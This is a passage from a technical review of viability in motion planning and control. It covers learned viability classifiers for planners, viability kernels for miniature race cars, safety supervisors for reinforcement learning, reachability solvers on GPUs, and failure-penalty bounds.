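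The collision test is the planner's only source of information about obstacles. A node just in front of a wall, with too little room left to turn, passes the test. Such a node often juts out into unexplored space, so it is the nearest node to many random targets. The planner keeps trying to extend it, and every attempt fails. Plain RRT doesn't record these failures, so it repeats them. With a simulated riderless bicycle, it made almost no progress in 20 minutes, and Kalisiak blames a few prominent unviable nodes for most of the wasted time.

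### What a search tree can prove

RRT-Blossom, an earlier planner by the same two researchers, does record failures. At each node it tries every action on a short list (three steering angles for a car, five for a bicycle). It marks an action dead if it leads to a collision or a fall. When all the actions at a node are dead, it marks the node dead and passes the result up to the node's parent. This is the backward marking procedure, restricted to states that the tree has reached. A dead node is better evidence that a state is unviable than a crash under one policy, because every listed action failed.

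The list may still lack the steering angle that would have saved the vehicle, and the planner holds each angle for a whole time step. Stopping the search early can also produce wrong labels. RRT-Blossom keeps a node alive as long as some of its actions remain untried, but every state in a training set needs a label of viable or unviable. A script that counts unfinished nodes as dead will label some viable states unviable. Waiting for the search to finish doesn't solve this, because a search from a viable state never finishes.

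Kalisiak and van de Panne trained the classifier only on viable states, because one surviving run is enough to show that a state is viable. RRT-Blossom uses its dead-end labels within a single search and then discards them.

### Learning from survivors

To collect viable states, the researchers let each vehicle take random actions, one every half second, and moved it back to an earlier state whenever it failed. Each vehicle's random walk lasted 100,000 simulated seconds, or nearly 28 hours. They discarded the last 10 seconds and labelled every remaining state viable, which gave just under 200,000 examples for each vehicle. Their rule requires only 10 seconds of survival, but in a single walk this long, almost every state has hours of driving after it. The 10-second limit would matter more for examples taken from short planner solutions, where the start of a long dead end could be labelled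 viable.

The researchers described each state by its local surroundings, using virtual sensors that measure the free distance along chosen paths, because a model indexed by map position would be useless in a different building.

| Vehicle | How it moves | What the classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| Inertial point | one of four thrusters always on, 0.5 to 5 m/s | free distance in the direction of travel, speed |
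| Car | constant speed, no brakes, turning radius at least 2.5 m | free distance straight ahead and along two curved "whiskers" |
| Bicycle | constant 2 m/s, steers both to balance and to turn | free distance ahead and 30° to each side, lean angle, rate of lean |

The point's inputs are gap and speed, the same two quantities that describe the braking car. The car's whiskers follow the paths it would take through a half-turn at full left or full right lock. Three straight sensors needed less computation but gave significantly worse results.

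The classifier is a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around examples of a single class. With $\lambda$ for the rescaled inputs and $\lambda_i$ for the training examples, it labels a state viable if

$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\gamma\lVert \lambda-\lambda_i\rVert^2}\ \ge\ \rho.$$

Training determines the weights $\alpha_i$ and the threshold $\rho$, and the researchers set $\gamma$ to 1 in the thesis experiments. Each term is large only when $\lambda$ is close to the example $\lambda_i$, so a state counts as viable if it resembles enough of the examples. Another setting caps the share of examples that may fall outside the boundary. The researchers set this cap at 1 per cent for the car and the bicycle, which allows the classifier to reject up to about 2,000 training examples that are known to be viable.

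The classifier labels a state "unviable" when it is unlike the training data, and a crash is only sometimes unavoidable from such a state. In the point's data, the smallest free distance rises with speed because a faster point needs more room to slow down. But the largest free distance falls with speed, because the training environment had no long straights in which to go fast. A classifier fitted to these data can therefore reject a fast-moving point because its free distance is larger than any in the training data at that speed.

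Adding the classifier to a planner changes only the collision check. After each collision test, the planner computes the sensor readings and queries the classifier, and it drops the new state if either check fails. The tree that grows backwards from the goal needs a second classifier, with rear-facing sensors, to judge whether the vehicle could have reached a state.

### How much faster the searches became

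All the training data came from one 30 m square of winding corridors. The thesis tests the models there, in a second, similar set of corridors, and in rooms with narrow doorways and small free-standing obstacles. The table gives RRT-Blossom's median planning time in seconds, first without the classifier and then with it.

| Vehicle | Training corridors | Other corridors | Rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
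| Inertial point | 38.9 → 6.3 | 230.3 → 25.9 | 311.0 → 57.2 |
| Car | 281.7 → 5.3 | 64.5 → 2.5 | 365.2 → 121.3 |
| Bicycle | 16.7 → 5.1 | 10.5 → 3.5 | 328.1 → 29.5 |

Planning became faster in all nine comparisons, by factors from 3 to 53. The factor of 53 is partly due to a weak baseline, since RRT-Blossom performed poorly with this car. Compared with RRT-CT, an older planner that took 74.5 s on the same problem, the speedup was about 14. The 2007 paper reports averages from a partly different set of environments, with factors from about 2 to 23. In some cases, planning time fell less than the number of collision checks. For the bicycle in its training corridors, the checks fell by a factor of 5 but the time by a factor of 3, because the sensors and the classifier also need computing time.

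The car in the rooms gained least from the classifier. Its median time fell to a third, but its average fell only from 384 to 269 s. Three of the 40 runs with the classifier found no route before the time limit, while all ten runs without it succeeded. The classifier may have ruled out every path through a doorway in the three failed runs, although the difference could easily be chance. The project's web page, *Motion planning with viability filtering*, which predates the thesis, reports that the planner eventually solved every query.

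### Narrow and wide passages

Two demonstrations in the thesis test the car's model in surroundings very unlike its training data. In one, a model trained in the winding corridors guided the search across a large open chamber. It rejected the middle of the chamber, where the car was in no danger, and the search tree stayed close to the right-hand wall. In the other, a model trained in an empty square handled the open space well but rejected the entrance to a narrow corridor, even though several branches were already heading into it. Kalisiak and van de Panne report good early results from training the car on a mixture of environments but give no figures.

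Both errors were on the cautious side, as expected from a classifier that rejects whatever is unfamiliar. Ambiguous readings can cause the opposite error. Suppose two corridors produce identical sensor readings, but one leads to an open hall and the other is a blind alley too narrow to turn in. The training data contain states from the first corridor only, because no vehicle survives the second. The classifier will therefore label both viable, however common blind alleys are, and more examples wouldn't help. Kalisiak suggests learning a probability of viability for each set of readings, which would at least express the uncertainty, but he didn't test this.

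The planner also can't correct its own model by using it, because once the classifier rejects unfamiliar states, the planner never explores them and gets no data on which were viable. The researchers propose using the classifier in a randomly chosen share of search rounds and increasing that share as the model gathers more data.

### What a wrong label costs

A false-safe error wastes a planner's time, because the planner keeps exploring a doomed branch until the ordinary collision test ends it, as it would have done without the classifier. The opposite error can prevent the planner from finding a solution, if the rejected states include the only way to reach the goal. To guard against this, the project page proposes running a second, unfiltered planner alongside the first and using the route from whichever finishes first. The vehicle doesn't move while they search.

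In a safety filter, the relative severity of the two errors is reversed. A needless correction is only a nuisance, but if the filter lets an unviable action through, no later collision test can undo it. According to the project page, the planning models make the two errors about equally often on average, which would not be enough to guarantee safety.

### Overriding the driver

The thesis nevertheless applies learned viability to vehicles under human control, using different models. In its simplest form, the system is a safety filter that replaces an unviable action with the viable one nearest to it:

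$$a=\underset{a':\,(s,a')\in Q_V}{\arg\min}\ \lVert a'-a_{\text{driver}}\rVert.$$

For a car on a closed track, Kalisiak drew a million random combinations of position and heading and labelled each one viable or unviable. He kept the 126,467 nearest the boundary between the two classes. This model gives a new state the label of the closest stored state. It uses map coordinates, so every new track needs its own model.

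The labels came from a quick test that counts a state as viable if the car can drive a full circle without a collision at either full left or full right lock. Completing the circle proves the state is viable, since the car could repeat it forever. Failing the test rules out only those two ways of driving, so in a corridor too narrow for a circle, a car would be labeled unviable even if it could simply follow the corridor. The unviable labels are therefore much closer to labels from a policy's own crashes than to those from an exhausted search. The car also has no stopping distance, an important departure from reality, because its driver sets the speed directly. The system corrects only the steering.

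Kalisiak tried this one-step check on a simulated lunar lander that moves only up and down, for which he could calculate the labels exactly. The check still failed because the boundary of the learned set was jagged. The lander left the viable states, couldn't get back and crashed. With a look-ahead of 30 steps, or one second, the lander slowed gently to a hover.

The car's system predicts the car's path ten steps ahead, a third of a second, assuming the driver holds the present steering angle. If that path leaves the viable states, the system tries nine steering angles and picks the one closest to the driver's that keeps the car inside. If all nine lead out, it picks the one that keeps the car inside longest. If the car is already outside, it picks the one that brings it back soonest. Because the boundary is jagged, the system ignores departures that last a single step. Assuming a fixed angle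 can cause errors in a winding corridor, where the way out may require steering first one way and then the other.

In the example run, the driver repeatedly tried to steer off the track, but the car stayed on it. The thesis shows similar runs among circular and triangular obstacles but doesn't report how often the system failed, so the runs show that the method can work but not how reliable it is. Shrinking the learned set to leave a margin would reduce false-safe errors, but Kalisiak found even moderate margins irritating to drive with because the car could no longer get close to the edge of the track.

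His models also assume that the obstacles do not move. If an obstacle near the far end of a tunnel shifts slightly and blocks the exit, every state in the tunnel can become unviable for a car that cannot stop or turn round. A model tied to one map would keep labelling those states viable until someone recomputed it.

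## Computing the viable states of a race track on a grid

A model that works for only one map is less of a drawback on a race track, because the walls don't move. With the map and a good model of the car, a computer can calculate the viable states before the first lap, without any crashes or training examples. Checking a state during the race then takes a single table look-up.

### The recursion and its rounding errors

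Let $K$ be the set of states in which the car is on the track, and let $F(x)$ contain the states it can reach from $x$ in one step, one for each available action. The *viability kernel algorithm*, which Saint-Pierre published in 1994, computes

$$K^0=K,\qquad K^{n+1}=\{\,x\in K^n:\ F(x)\cap K^n\neq\varnothing\,\}.$$

Like Heim and Spröwitz's procedure for the running leg, the algorithm deletes states until every remaining state has an action that leads to another remaining state. If there are finitely many states, the algorithm must stop, because every round except the last removes at least one.

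An action taken at one grid point almost never leads exactly to another. The usual remedy is to put a box around each resulting state, with a half-width $r$ of half the grid spacing, so that the box always contains a grid point. This effectively rounds each new state to the nearest grid point.

Rounding can let unviable states into the kernel. Suppose the grid for the braking car has a point every 2 m, and the car is 2 m from the obstacle at 8 m/s and needs 4 m to stop. If it coasts for one step of 0.1 s, it covers 0.8 m and arrives at 1.2 m, which the algorithm rounds back to 2 m. On the grid, the car can therefore coast forever without getting closer, so the algorithm labels the state viable. The real car would hit the obstacle at 5.7 m/s even under full braking.

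Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, prevent this by treating the rounding error as an opponent. If two states differ by at most $r$ in every coordinate and the car takes the same action in both, the next states differ by at most $Lr$, where the constant $L$ depends on the vehicle model. The opponent may shift each new state by any error $v$ up to this size, and the recursion becomes

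$$K^{n+1}=\{\,x\in K^n:\ \forall v\in[-Lr,Lr]^d,\ \ (F(x)+v)\cap K^n\neq\varnothing\,\},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. A state now survives a round only if the car has an answer to every possible error. The answer may depend on the error, which is reasonable because the real car can measure where it is between grid points.

The result is called the *discriminating kernel*, or here the robust kernel. It guarantees that from anywhere in the cell around a kept grid point, some action leads to another kept cell. The standard kernel does not guarantee this away from the grid points. Liniger and Lygeros also fix two smaller problems. A program can test only finitely many errors, so they modify the algorithm to cover those in between. They also reject actions that take the car off the track and back on within a single step.

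The guarantee makes the algorithm reject some viable states. In the example with the 2 m grid, the opponent can push the car at least 1 m closer to the obstacle at every step. The algorithm now correctly rejects the 2 m gap, but it also rejects a 6 m gap, from which the real car would stop with 2 m to spare.

### Miniature race cars

Liniger and Lygeros tested both kernels on 1:43 scale cars, about 10 cm long, on a track 37 cm wide at ETH Zurich. A detailed model of the car has six state variables: two for position, one for heading, and three for forward speed, sideways speed and rate of turn. A fine grid in six dimensions would be far too large, so they replaced the last three variables with a list of 129 *modes*. In each mode, the car holds all three constant, as it would in a long steady bend. It drives in one mode for 0.16 s, then switches to another. The planner allows only switches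 that the detailed model could complete in about half that time.

The grid has four dimensions, two for position and one each for heading and mode. The coarse grid has 65.5 million points spaced 4 cm apart, and the fine grid has 157.3 million spaced 3 cm apart. No mode is slower than 0.6 m/s, so the modelled car cannot stop. A state is therefore viable only if the car can keep driving within the track forever. The standard algorithm found about 35 per cent of the grid points viable at every resolution. The robust kernel was smaller than the standard one on coarse grids and came close to it as the grid got finer.

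The car's planner compares every permitted sequence of three modes, which covers just under half a second of driving, and picks the one that gets farthest along the track. A second controller then follows this path using the detailed model. Without a kernel, the planner discards only the sequences that leave the track within that half-second. The sequence it picks often ends in a state from which the car can no longer stay on the track. This is the same error as labelling a state viable because a simulated run from it ended too early to show the crash.

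With a kernel, the planner checks at each mode switch whether the state is in the kernel, and stops extending the sequence if it isn't. It no longer has to check whether the car touches the edge of the track between switches. The table gives the results of simulating each controller for 200 s, or about 23 laps. Violations are the time steps, out of 10,000, that the car spent outside the track limits.

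| Kernel | Mean lap | Violations | Planning time, median and maximum | Time to compute kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.77 s | 10 | 43.7 ms, 334 ms | none |
| Standard, coarse grid | 8.57 s | 0 | 0.90 ms, 8.0 ms | 5 hours |
| Standard, fine grid | 8.39 s | 3 | 0.87 ms, 7.6 ms | 12 hours |
| Robust, coarse grid | 8.60 s | 1 | 0.87 ms, 7.5 ms | 44 hours |
| Robust, fine grid | 8.41 s | 6 | 1.03 ms, 6.5 ms | 110 hours |

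The kernel's clearest benefit is faster planning. The controller needs a new plan every 20 ms, and the planner without a kernel usually takes more than twice that, so it could not drive a real car with this horizon. With a kernel, the planner is more than 40 times faster. The number of sequences it has to search still grows exponentially with their length. When the researchers lengthened them to four modes, the median planning time rose to 17 ms and the maximum to 114 ms, while the mean lap time improved by only 0.01 s.

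The lap times also fell, by 2 to 4 per cent, but the violations show little about safety because even the controller without a kernel spent only 0.1 per cent of its time off the track. The robust kernels led to slightly more violations than the standard ones on both grids, although the counts are too small to rank them. The guarantees of both kinds of kernel apply to the four-dimensional model, whereas the simulated car follows the detailed one. Liniger and Lygeros describe the driving with the robust kernel as safer because of its style, in which the car slows earlier before bends and leaves them faster.

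The researchers placed obstacles on the track and recomputed both kernels on the coarse grid. In the harder of two layouts, the robust algorithm deleted every state, although the controller using the standard kernel still got round the track. An empty kernel is a correct inner approximation, but it is useless for driving. The researchers attribute the failure to the allowance for rounding and the model's inability to stop.

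On the real cars, the two coarse-grid controllers had median laps of 8.86 s (standard) and 8.94 s (robust), with 42 and 46 violations in a 200-second run. This count was stricter because it included every moment the car was within 0.5 cm of the edge, but the researchers attribute the increase mainly to differences between the model and the car. They had moved the track limits inwards by 1.5 cm when computing the kernels. Whenever the car still left the kernel, the planner treated it as being in the nearest viable neighbouring cell, and if there was none, the car made an emergency stop.

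### Learning to drive without crashing

The same table of viable states can protect a car while a program learns to drive it. In *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap*, Evans, Betz and colleagues (2022) used such a table to build a safety filter, which they call a supervisor, for F1Tenth cars. These are one-tenth-scale racing cars with a laser scanner and an onboard computer. The researchers fixed the speed at 2 m/s, so the state contains only position and heading. Their grid has 40 points per metre in each direction and 41 headings, or 65,600 states per square metre of track. The car can choose among nine steering angles. They used the standard recursion, without the allowance for rounding.

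Ten times a second, the learning agent proposes a steering angle. The supervisor predicts the car's next state with a vehicle model and looks it up in the kernel. If the state is viable, the car carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, a *pure pursuit* controller takes over for that step and steers towards the centre line. From every state in the kernel, at least one action keeps the car in the kernel, but pure pursuit may not choose such an action. The method relies on the centre line usually being the safest place to head for.

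Unlike an ordinary learning agent, which is penalized when it crashes, this agent receives a penalty of −1 whenever the supervisor intervenes, and no other reward. If the kernel is correct, the penalty is assigned to the critical pair itself. Each intervention also ends a training episode, because the agent's action no longer determines the car's next state. The car keeps driving, so one lap can contain many episodes.

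In simulation, the supervised agents needed 6,000 training steps on each of four scaled-down Formula 1 tracks, compared with 40,000 for agents that learned by crashing. In tests without the supervisor, the agents that had trained with it completed more laps and drove faster on all four tracks. On the Monaco track, they completed 95 per cent of their laps, compared with 70 per cent for the others.

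The researchers also trained an agent from scratch on a physical car, which never crashed. At first the car swerved from side to side and the supervisor corrected most of its actions, but it improved markedly after about 400 steps. Training took two laps, or about 800 steps, and around ten minutes, because the car stopped after every 20 steps to update its network.

Without the supervisor, this agent lapped the real track in 32.5 s, while an agent trained for 30,000 steps in simulation took 35.5 s on the same car. On a second track that neither had seen, the times were 10.1 s and 12.8 s. Training on the real car avoids errors in the simulator, which probably explains only part of the difference. The two agents also learned from different rewards, and the supervised method was already 1.7 s faster in simulation on the first track.

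### Faster cars and larger tables

At a constant 2 m/s, the supervisor never has to decide whether a car is going too fast for the next bend. Evans, Jordaan and Engelbrecht (2023), in *Safe reinforcement learning for high-speed autonomous racing*, extended it to speeds of up to 6 m/s, in simulation only. They added a fourth dimension, made up of 30 combinations of speed and steering angle, and left out any that would make the tyres slide. With a friction coefficient $b$, gravity $g$, wheelbase $\ell$ and steering angle $\delta$, the highest permitted speed is

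$$v_{\max}=\sqrt{\frac{b\,g\,\ell}{\tan|\delta|}}.$$

With their values, the car is limited to 2 m/s at full steering lock and to a steering angle of less than 3 degrees at 6 m/s.

The tables for the four tracks contain 225 to 559 million states, of which 44 to 45 per cent are viable. The recursion took 29 to 31 rounds, each representing 0.2 s of driving. From a state deleted in round $n$, the best driver could stay on the track for $n$ steps, so some deleted states lie about six seconds before the car leaves the track, at least on the grid. The longest window in the crash predictors described earlier would only just reach back that far.

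The researchers tested the supervisor with a driver that chose its speed and steering at random. There were no crashes in 50 laps, and the supervisor overrode 74 to 77 per cent of the driver's choices. They conclude that the supervisor can guarantee safety, but 50 laps without a crash are not enough to establish that. The result also depends as much on the pure pursuit controller as on the kernel, because pure pursuit made about three quarters of the decisions.

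The supervisor needs the car's position, but it tolerated some error in it. When the random position errors had a standard deviation of 20 cm, the random driver crashed on only one lap across all the speeds tested. At 60 cm, it crashed on most laps. The supervisor also slowed down a competent driver in the corners. The researchers suggest this is because the kernel treats each action as lasting 0.2 s, although the action can change every 0.1 s. A shorter time step would have needed a finer grid, which was too large to compute.

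Agents trained with this supervisor needed 10,000 training steps, a fifth as many as ordinary agents. When tested without the supervisor, they drove more slowly than the ordinary agents on every track but finished more often. On the Monaco track they completed every lap, compared with 45 per cent for the ordinary agents, which stayed close to top speed even in the bends.

### What another dimension costs

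With 50 grid points per dimension, a three-dimensional table has $50^3=125{,}000$ states and a six-dimensional one has $50^6$, or about 15.6 billion. Halving the spacing multiplies the number of states by 8 in three dimensions and by 64 in six. The algorithm also has to try the available actions at each state. Storing the results takes a lot of memory too. On Liniger and Lygeros's coarse grid, the table of viable states takes up 65 MB and the table of viable actions 1.8 GB.

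If the work per state and the number of rounds stayed the same as in their runs, a six-dimensional table of 15.6 billion states would take their computer about 50 days with the standard algorithm and 14 months with the robust one. That is why both racing projects reduce the car's motion to a short list of modes, although the kernel then describes a simpler car than the one on the track.

Computing times matter even more if the table has to change during the drive, because a wet patch or a new obstacle can make a precomputed kernel wrong. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, present a solver for graphics processors (GPUs) that is fast enough to recompute some small problems at every control step. Instead of a yes or no, it stores a safety value $V$ at each grid point. At the start, $V$ is the distance to the failure set, with a negative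 sign inside it. The solver then works backwards in time. In discrete steps, the calculation amounts to

$$V_{n+1}(x)=\min\Big\{V_n(x),\ \max_a\min_d V_n\big(T(x,a,d)\big)\Big\},$$

where $d$ is a disturbance, such as wind or the moves of an opponent. Where $V$ ends up at or below zero, the worst disturbance can force a failure within the horizon whatever the controller does. The solver itself uses the continuous-time form of this rule, a partial differential equation named after Hamilton, Jacobi and Isaacs.

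The table shows how often the solver could recompute the whole set on a workstation GPU and on an embedded computer that a robot could carry.

| Problem | Dimensions | Points per dimension | Workstation | Embedded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle drifting in steady wind | 2 | 200 | 147 Hz | 54 Hz |
| Vehicle drifting in uneven wind | 2 | 200 | 74 Hz | 27 Hz |
| Pursuit and evasion | 3 | 51 | 112 Hz | 35 Hz |
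| Pursuit and evasion | 3 | 101 | 9.8 Hz | 2.8 Hz |
| Pursuit and evasion | 4 | 31 | 61 Hz | 19 Hz |
| Pursuit and evasion | 4 | 51 | 4.5 Hz | not reported |

In three dimensions, going from 51 to 101 points per dimension multiplies the number of points by about 8 but the computing time by 11, because a finer grid also needs shorter time steps. In four dimensions, only the grid with 31 points per dimension is fast enough for a 30 Hz control loop, and its points would be a metre apart along a 30 m stretch of road. Liniger and Lygeros's coarse table has almost ten times as many points as the largest four-dimensional grid here.

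Weekly and Bayen state that the exponential growth remains and that they "only move the constants". With 50 points in each of six dimensions, one copy of the values would fill 62 GB, three times the memory of their workstation card. Even if it fitted, one update would take more than eight minutes at the per-point speed of the largest four-dimensional run, and each point would need more computation in six dimensions.

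The boundary of the computed set is also slightly uncertain. Using faster, lower-precision arithmetic changes the classification of up to 0.1 per cent of the four-dimensional grid, and Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the boundary as unclassified. The choice of numerical method has a larger effect. With default settings, their unviable set in four dimensions was about 7 per cent smaller than an established solver's. The two agreed to within 0.6 per cent only after Weekly and Bayen matched how both programs treat the edge of the grid and smooth the solution. Unlike the robust kernel, this method does not consistently err on the side of caution, so a filter that uses it needs a margin.

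The solver's test problems don't include a race car or a road vehicle with realistic tyres. Its one closed-loop demonstration uses the reachable areas to decide which of six simulated quadcopters should go to wildfires. Weekly and Bayen suggest that a car could use the solver to update its safety boundary as the road's friction changes, but they leave testing the solver as a safety filter to future work. For problems with more than four dimensions, they recommend splitting the system into smaller parts or approximating the value function with a neural network.

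## Learning the viable set without a model of the dynamics

The race-track tables all depend on equations for the car's next state. Without such equations, a program can still try an action, observe the next state and record whether the system failed. Heim and colleagues found that a program could learn a good estimate of the viable set from this feedback for two small simulated systems, although it had to fail many times.

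### A spaceship as a test system

The first of the two is the hovership, the continuous version of the four-height spaceship. It is nothing like a car, since it has no speed, no steering and no obstacles. Its only state variable is its position $s$, which increases towards the ground. Once a second it picks a thrust $a$ of up to 0.5, and until the next choice its position changes at the rate

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=0.1+\tanh(0.75\,s)-a.$$

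A ship that starts at $s=0.6$, past the point of no return at $s=0.56$, and fires at full thrust still hits the ground after about seven seconds. A learner therefore faces a small version of the car's problem, in which several decisions separate the mistake from the crash. Because there is only one state variable and one action, researchers can also compute the true viable set by brute force and check the learned set against it, which nobody can do for a real car in traffic.

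### How much viable action is left

Heim and colleagues give each state a *safety measure* $\Lambda(s)$, the amount of viable action left in that state, instead of a yes or no. This is the number of viable actions when the list of actions is finite, and the length of the viable range when the action is continuous. At $s=0.25$ the hovership needs a thrust of at least 0.07, so the measure is about 0.43. At $s=0.5$ it needs at least 0.41, so the measure is 0.09, and beyond $s=0.56$ the measure is zero.

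A state-action pair gets the measure of the state it leads to:

$$\Lambda_Q(s,a)=\Lambda(T(s,a)).$$

Apart from borderline cases, a state-action pair is viable exactly when the measure $\Lambda_Q$ is positive, so knowing the measure is enough to find the viable set. The measure also indicates how precise the controller has to be.

Heim and colleagues suggest keeping the measure above some level $\lambda$ as a reserve against disturbances, and say that the system can then hold that level indefinitely. This doesn't follow from the definition when $\lambda$ is above zero, because a state may have three viable actions that all lead to a state with only one.

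The measure gives earlier warning when the controller decides less often. For the braking car at 20 m/s, every braking level is viable at gaps above 27 m, about three quarters of the braking range is viable at 26.5 m, and no braking level is viable at 25 m. The measure falls from its maximum to zero within 2 m, which the car covers in a tenth of a second. At a hundred decisions a second, it would fall to zero within 20 cm. For the hovership, which decides once a second, the decline is much more gradual.

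### Copying the measure backwards

After each step, the program updates its estimate for the pair it has just tried:

$$\hat\Lambda_Q(s,a)\leftarrow\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the system failed,}\\ \hat\Lambda(s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\hat\Lambda(s')$ is the program's current estimate of how much of the action space is viable in the next state. The zero label after a crash is certain, but every other label is copied from an estimate that may be wrong.

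Suppose the program in the four-height version initially treats all three actions as viable at every height. When the ship drops from height 3 to height 4, the program gives that state-action pair a value of 3, although the ship can no longer avoid the ground. Once the program has tried all three actions at height 4 and crashed each time, its estimate for that height is 0. The next time the ship drops from 3 to 4, the program copies that 0 back to the pair. This is the same as the backward marking procedure, except that the program can mark only what it tries and has to repeat a transition to update an outdated label.

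Staying at height 3 is viable and leads back to height 3. If the program wrongly rates every action there as not viable, it copies back a 0 after staying, and the error remains. No single observation can correct it, because a ship that has survived one more step might still crash later.

The proof described earlier covers only the unviable pairs, and it requires the program to keep sampling all pairs at random forever. For the estimates of the viable pairs to converge as well, the program must also start with estimates at least as high as the true values. Heim and colleagues call these conditions impractical. High initial estimates also encourage the program to try actions that fail.

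### Optimistic labels and cautious actions

In a continuous system the program never tries the same pair twice, so it has to generalise. Heim and colleagues use a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts a mean and a variance for every pair. The variance is small near the samples and larger farther away. They treat the predicted probability of a value below zero as the probability that the pair is unviable.

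The program keeps two estimates of the viable set. The optimistic set contains the state-action pairs whose probability of being viable exceeds a fairly low threshold, and the program uses it only to compute labels. The cautious set has a stricter threshold and can also require a minimum measure. The program picks the action in the cautious set with the highest variance, where it has the most to learn. If the cautious set contains no available action, the program takes the action most likely to be safe. After a crash, it restarts from a random state that it considers safe.

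For the hovership, the researchers deliberately chose a bad initial guess, with most of the optimistic set outside the true viable set. After 250 samples, about 20 of which (8 per cent) ended in a crash, the learned set was close to the true one. For the running leg, the initial guess was a small region around a known gait. After 500 samples, 8 per cent of which ended in failure, the learned set was conservative but nearly complete.

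The leg fell more often along one edge of the viable set, where the measure drops abruptly. Elsewhere the measure shrinks gradually towards the edge, so the program could infer where the edge was from very few falls. This would help little with a car that makes ten decisions a second, because the car's measure drops from maximum to zero within one decision.

Knowing the true answer also helped the researchers choose suitable settings for the Gaussian process. They recommend the method for systems in which failures are costly but not critical, so a car could use it only in a simulator or on a padded test track. They also expected that scaling up the method would require a model of the dynamics. Eisele and colleagues later used such a model, and report at least a hundred times fewer failures during training than established methods on two simulated tasks.

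### Only the mistakes that the controller would make

Much of what the hovership learned would never matter to a particular controller. In their paper on exploration requirements, Massiani and colleagues consider a nominal policy and a filter that, like Kalisiak's, replaces each proposed action with the nearest one it accepts. The filter accepts the pairs in a learned constraint set $K$, whereas an ideal filter would use the true viable set $Q_V$. The two sets can differ without changing the filter's choices. Massiani and colleagues define a *critical set*, which consists of the critical pairs whose actions are no farther from the nominal action than the nearest viable action is. They prove that if $K$ is closed and contains the ideal filter's choices, the two filters agree in every viable state if and only if $K$ contains nothing from the critical set.

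The proof relies on $K$ containing the nearest viable action, which means the filter picks an action at least that close to the nominal one. Any action that close is either viable or in the critical set. If $K$ excludes the critical set, the filter's choice must be viable, so it is also the ideal filter's choice. If $K$ contains a critical action, that action is at least as close as the ideal filter's choice, so the two filters disagree.

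The hovership in this paper has a stronger engine, with thrust up to 0.8, and a nominal policy of $a=0.7-0.3s$. With the gravity given above, the point of no return moves to about 1.16. At $s=1$, the nominal thrust is 0.4, but the ship needs at least 0.61 to stay viable. $K$ must therefore contain 0.61 and exclude everything from 0.19 up to just below 0.61. Thrusts under 0.19 also make a crash unavoidable, but $K$ may label them viable, because 0.61 is closer to 0.4 and the filter will always choose it instead. $K$ may also leave out most of the viable thrusts above 0.61. The filter can therefore be safe for this policy even if $K$ contains false-safe errors and omits viable pairs.

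The theorem also suggests that a program can collect the data by running the filtered nominal policy, without exploring at random. The policy keeps choosing critical actions for as long as $K$ contains them, and the resulting crashes correct $K$ at the states and actions the policy reaches.

Massiani and colleagues tested this with the Gaussian process algorithm from the earlier paper, in 20 episodes of at most ten steps. With the linear policy above, the program collected 196 samples and crashed four times, the last time in episode 15. The final set underestimated the true viable set by 43 per cent, but the thrust differed from the ideal filter's by only 2 per cent of the thrust range on average, and by 10 per cent at most. When they replaced the linear policy with one that proposes thrusts at random, the program had to learn nearly the whole set. After 197 samples, it underestimated the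 viable set by 9 per cent.

The saving depends on the nominal policy staying fixed. If a learning agent proposes the actions, the critical set moves whenever the agent changes, and a previously harmless false-safe error can become one that the filter acts on. A constraint learned with a careful driver could therefore fail with a reckless one.

### How large a failure penalty has to be

Designers of reinforcement learning systems often subtract a penalty $p$ from the reward when the system fails, instead of using a filter. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues prove that this works if the penalty exceeds a finite threshold $p^*$, assuming that each action has a deterministic outcome and that no run through the unviable states lasts longer than $T_f$ steps. Every policy that maximises the penalised reward then avoids failure from all viable states and earns as much as the best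 safe policy. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, because an optimal policy that starts in a viable state never incurs it.

In discrete time, a sufficient threshold is

$$p^*=\frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma}+\frac{R_{Q_U}-R_{Q_V}}{\gamma}-V_{\min}\right],$$

where $R_U$ is the highest reward per step in an unviable state, $R_{Q_U}$ the highest reward for an unviable pair, $R_{Q_V}$ the lowest for a viable pair, and $V_{\min}$ the lowest value of any viable state under the best safe policy. The bracket bounds what a policy could gain by giving up safety. The factor in front compensates for discounting, since the penalty may arrive as late as $T_f$ steps after the system enters an unviable state.

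Suppose the braking car earns a reward of $v/20$ at each step, which is between 0 and 1. From speeds of up to 20 m/s, it can delay an unavoidable crash by at most 25 steps. A penalty of about 31 is then enough with a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, but the formula gives 146 for 0.9 and 1.5 million for 0.6. If the car makes a hundred decisions a second, with $\gamma=0.99$ and the same reward per step, the formula gives about 1,150. Smaller penalties may also work, because the formula gives an upper bound on the penalty needed.

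The necessary penalty also depends on the reward. Massiani and colleagues computed value functions for a simplified satellite that must neither crash nor drift out of radio range, with $\gamma=0.6$. When they rewarded the satellite only for reaching its target orbit, any positive penalty was enough. A reward of 1 for being at about the right height, whatever its speed, raised the necessary penalty to 111, because the satellite could also collect this reward in unviable states. When they instead subtracted reward for high speeds and thruster use, the necessary penalty was 136.

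With a large enough penalty for failure, a cut-off on the value function also separates viable states from unviable ones, which gives the viability kernel. In the satellite example with added penalties for speed and thrust, however, the cut-off had to lie between −4.54 and −4.53. A neural network's approximation errors could easily exceed that range, and the guarantee doesn't cover neural networks anyway, or tasks that allow a small risk of failure. The theorem also describes the optimal policy, not the process of learning it, so it doesn't conflict with the results of Lipton and colleagues, whose networks lost what they had learned about crashes however heavy the penalty was.

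### Rewarding a policy for keeping its options open

A policy that is optimal and safe may still drive right along the edge of the viable set, where a small disturbance causes a crash. *Viability of Future Actions* examines a common technique that can counteract this. *Entropy regularisation* adds a bonus for randomness, so that the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big].$$

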